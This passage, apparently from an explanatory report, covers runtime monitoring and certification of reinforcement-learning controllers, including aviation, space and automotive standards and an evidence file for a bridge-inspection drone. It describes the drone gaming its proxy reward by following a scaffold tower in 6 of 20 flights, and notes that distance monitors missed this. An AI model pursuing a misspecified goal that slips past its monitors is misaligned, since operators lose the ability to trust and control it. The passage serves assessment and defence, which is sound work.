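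A detector can also miss a serious change because every input looks normal. When InnoCube's wheels failed to respond after being switched on, the satellite had a pointing error and a stationary wheel, both common at the start of training runs. The anomaly was in how the wheels responded to commands. If the controller commands a stationary wheel to speed up by 50 rpm per second for five seconds, the wheel should reach 250 rpm, so a reading of zero reveals the fault.

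The lane-keeping example gives this kind of check a precise form. The monitor predicts the next error by assuming that the vehicle's response strength b is 1:

predicted x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t)

The prediction error is |b − 1| times the size of the correction u. On the training vehicles, with b between 0.85 and 1.15, the error is at most 0.15 times the correction. At b = 1.2 it is 0.2 times the correction, so the monitor can raise an alarm after one step, while the policy with k = 1.7 would take eleven steps to leave the lane. With noisy sensors, distinguishing 0.2 from 0.15 would take longer.

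The same monitor would raise an alarm at b = 1.8 for the policy with k = 1, even though that policy still works there. The monitor detects that the vehicle has changed, which doesn't always mean that the agent will fail. It also doesn't show whether an agent is pursuing the right goal.

NIST (2026), the American standards institute, describes best practices and validated methods for monitoring deployed AI as "nascent". The specification on the subject from DIN, the German standards body, *Goals, Methods and Metrics for Automated/Semi-Automated Runtime Monitoring of AI Systems* (2025), covers only "non-adversarial" loss of performance, so it excludes failures that an opponent deliberately sets up, as KataGo's opponent did.

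### What do current rules and standards require?

Aviation has the most detailed proposals about performance outside training data, but none is yet a binding rule for reinforcement learning. In its Concept Paper, EASA warns that reusing a model under different operating limits can make it inaccurate or less robust, so it asks for an impact assessment first. EASA's formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, would turn such guidance into detailed specifications. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow. AVweb reported in September 2026, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that a second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

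The next draft of the Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03, does include reinforcement learning. It also extends to "advanced automation", including operations with no human user present (EASA, 2026).

The aviation industry is writing its own standard, a single text named both ARP6983 and ED-324, through the American organisation SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE. In August 2025, their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target. That date has slipped, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page also lists a separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

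For spacecraft, ECSS's handbook offers guidance but sets no requirements. ECSS expects machine learning to help with behaviour not encountered in training "as long as it is within the training domain", whereas InnoCube's flights might suggest that it can help more widely. The handbook covers only supervised and unsupervised learning, so Djebko and colleagues took their Safety Cage from a document that doesn't address reinforcement-learning controllers like theirs. The handbook also excludes Category A software, whose failure could be catastrophic. ECSS acknowledges that its existing software requirements suit deterministic control programs and that each project still has to define its own standards for AI.

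Makers of road vehicles can use ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on safety and artificial intelligence. According to BSI, the British standards body, it sets out safety-related properties that a manufacturer can use to build a convincing safety argument. Slides by the certification company exida show that it also has a clause on measures during operation. ASAM, an automotive standards association, publishes OpenODD, a format for writing a vehicle's operating limits so that software can read them. A monitor could compare current conditions with those limits. A United Nations working group has been revising its guidance on automated driving outside a vehicle's operating limits, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*.

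The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, including against faults in their surroundings, but sets no maximum failure rate. In aviation, the Act applies through sector rules, and EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. An amendment postponed the Act's high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). These duties will now apply first to stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and later to AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

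| Document | Scope | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Systems that assist or cooperate with people | Guidance since March 2024, not law |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation | Draft; comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | General specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation | Proposal; comments closed in March, and no final rule yet |
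| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Aeronautical systems that use machine learning | Draft; EUROCAE target 31 December 2026, with the reinforcement-learning report due on 30 June 2027 |
| ECSS handbook | Supervised and unsupervised learning in space projects, except Category A | Guidance since November 2024 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published in December 2024 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | High-risk AI systems | In law, but applying from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |

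### An evidence file for the bridge drone

An assessor can question applicants before these documents become final. EASA already suggests that authorities ask applicants what a system is for, what it should not do, what evidence supports it and how they will monitor it in use. For a reinforcement-learning agent, the assessor should also request the training specification and evidence from conditions outside it.

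Suppose a company wants approval to fly its bridge drone in wind of up to 10 metres per second. The policy was trained in simulated wind of up to 8 metres per second, and its reward included points for staying 3 metres from the nearest surface. The file might contain the following.

| Item | The company's entry | What the assessor should check |
|---|---|---|
| Use and limits | Road bridges, dry weather, wind up to 10 m/s, nobody underneath | Whether an operator can verify each limit before take-off |
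| Training record | Wind 0–8 m/s, camera load 0–400 g, all reward terms, and an identifier for the network's weights | Which requested conditions lie outside training |
| Pass mark | Failure rate below 1%; any contact, or more than 5% of photographs missing, counts as a failure | That the company fixed it before the first test |
| Flights in wind of 0–8 m/s | 310 flights, no failures | The upper bound, which is just under 1% |
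| Flights in wind of 8–10 m/s | 60 flights, no failures | The upper bound, which is 4.9% |
| Combined conditions | Tests of every pair among wind, load, light and battery charge | Results for each of the six pairs, not just the average |
| Training runs | Scores for all five policies trained with the same method | Whether the delivered policy is an unusually good one |
| Test of purpose | 20 flights with a scaffold tower beside the bridge; the drone followed the tower in 6 | What the drone was doing when it left the bridge |
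| Failure search | A sequence of gusts that pushes the drone into a girder | How likely the gusts are, and whether the search finds known faults |
| Monitor and fallback | 100 forced handovers, no crashes; false alarms in 1% of flights | Whether the handovers began in realistic emergencies |
| Monitoring in use | Flight logs, a named reviewer, and conditions for suspending flights | Who can ground the drone, and how quickly |

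The flights support approval in wind of up to 8 metres per second. They don't support approval up to 10 metres per second, because 60 flights without a failure are compatible with a failure rate almost five times the permitted rate. The company could continue testing in stronger wind over closed ground, with a pilot ready to take over. A new series of 299 flights without a failure in that wind would meet the 1% limit. Combining the 310 calmer flights with the 60 windy ones would also produce a bound below 1%, but that bound would apply only to the same mix of weather.

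The scaffold test is more troubling, because the drone flew well while inspecting the wrong structure. In the simulator, the bridge was the only surface, so staying near the bridge and staying near any surface earned the same reward. The wind tests couldn't reveal this problem. A monitor that checks distance and speed wouldn't detect it either, because the drone kept a safe distance from the tower.

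The company could exclude sites with another structure close to the bridge. The drone could then be used at fewer sites, but the existing flight tests would still count, provided they took place at sites like those that remain. Alternatively, the company could add towers, cranes and parked lorries to the simulator, reward the drone only for staying near the bridge, and retrain it. The company would have to run new flight tests on the new weights, but it could reuse its limits, pass mark and test plans.
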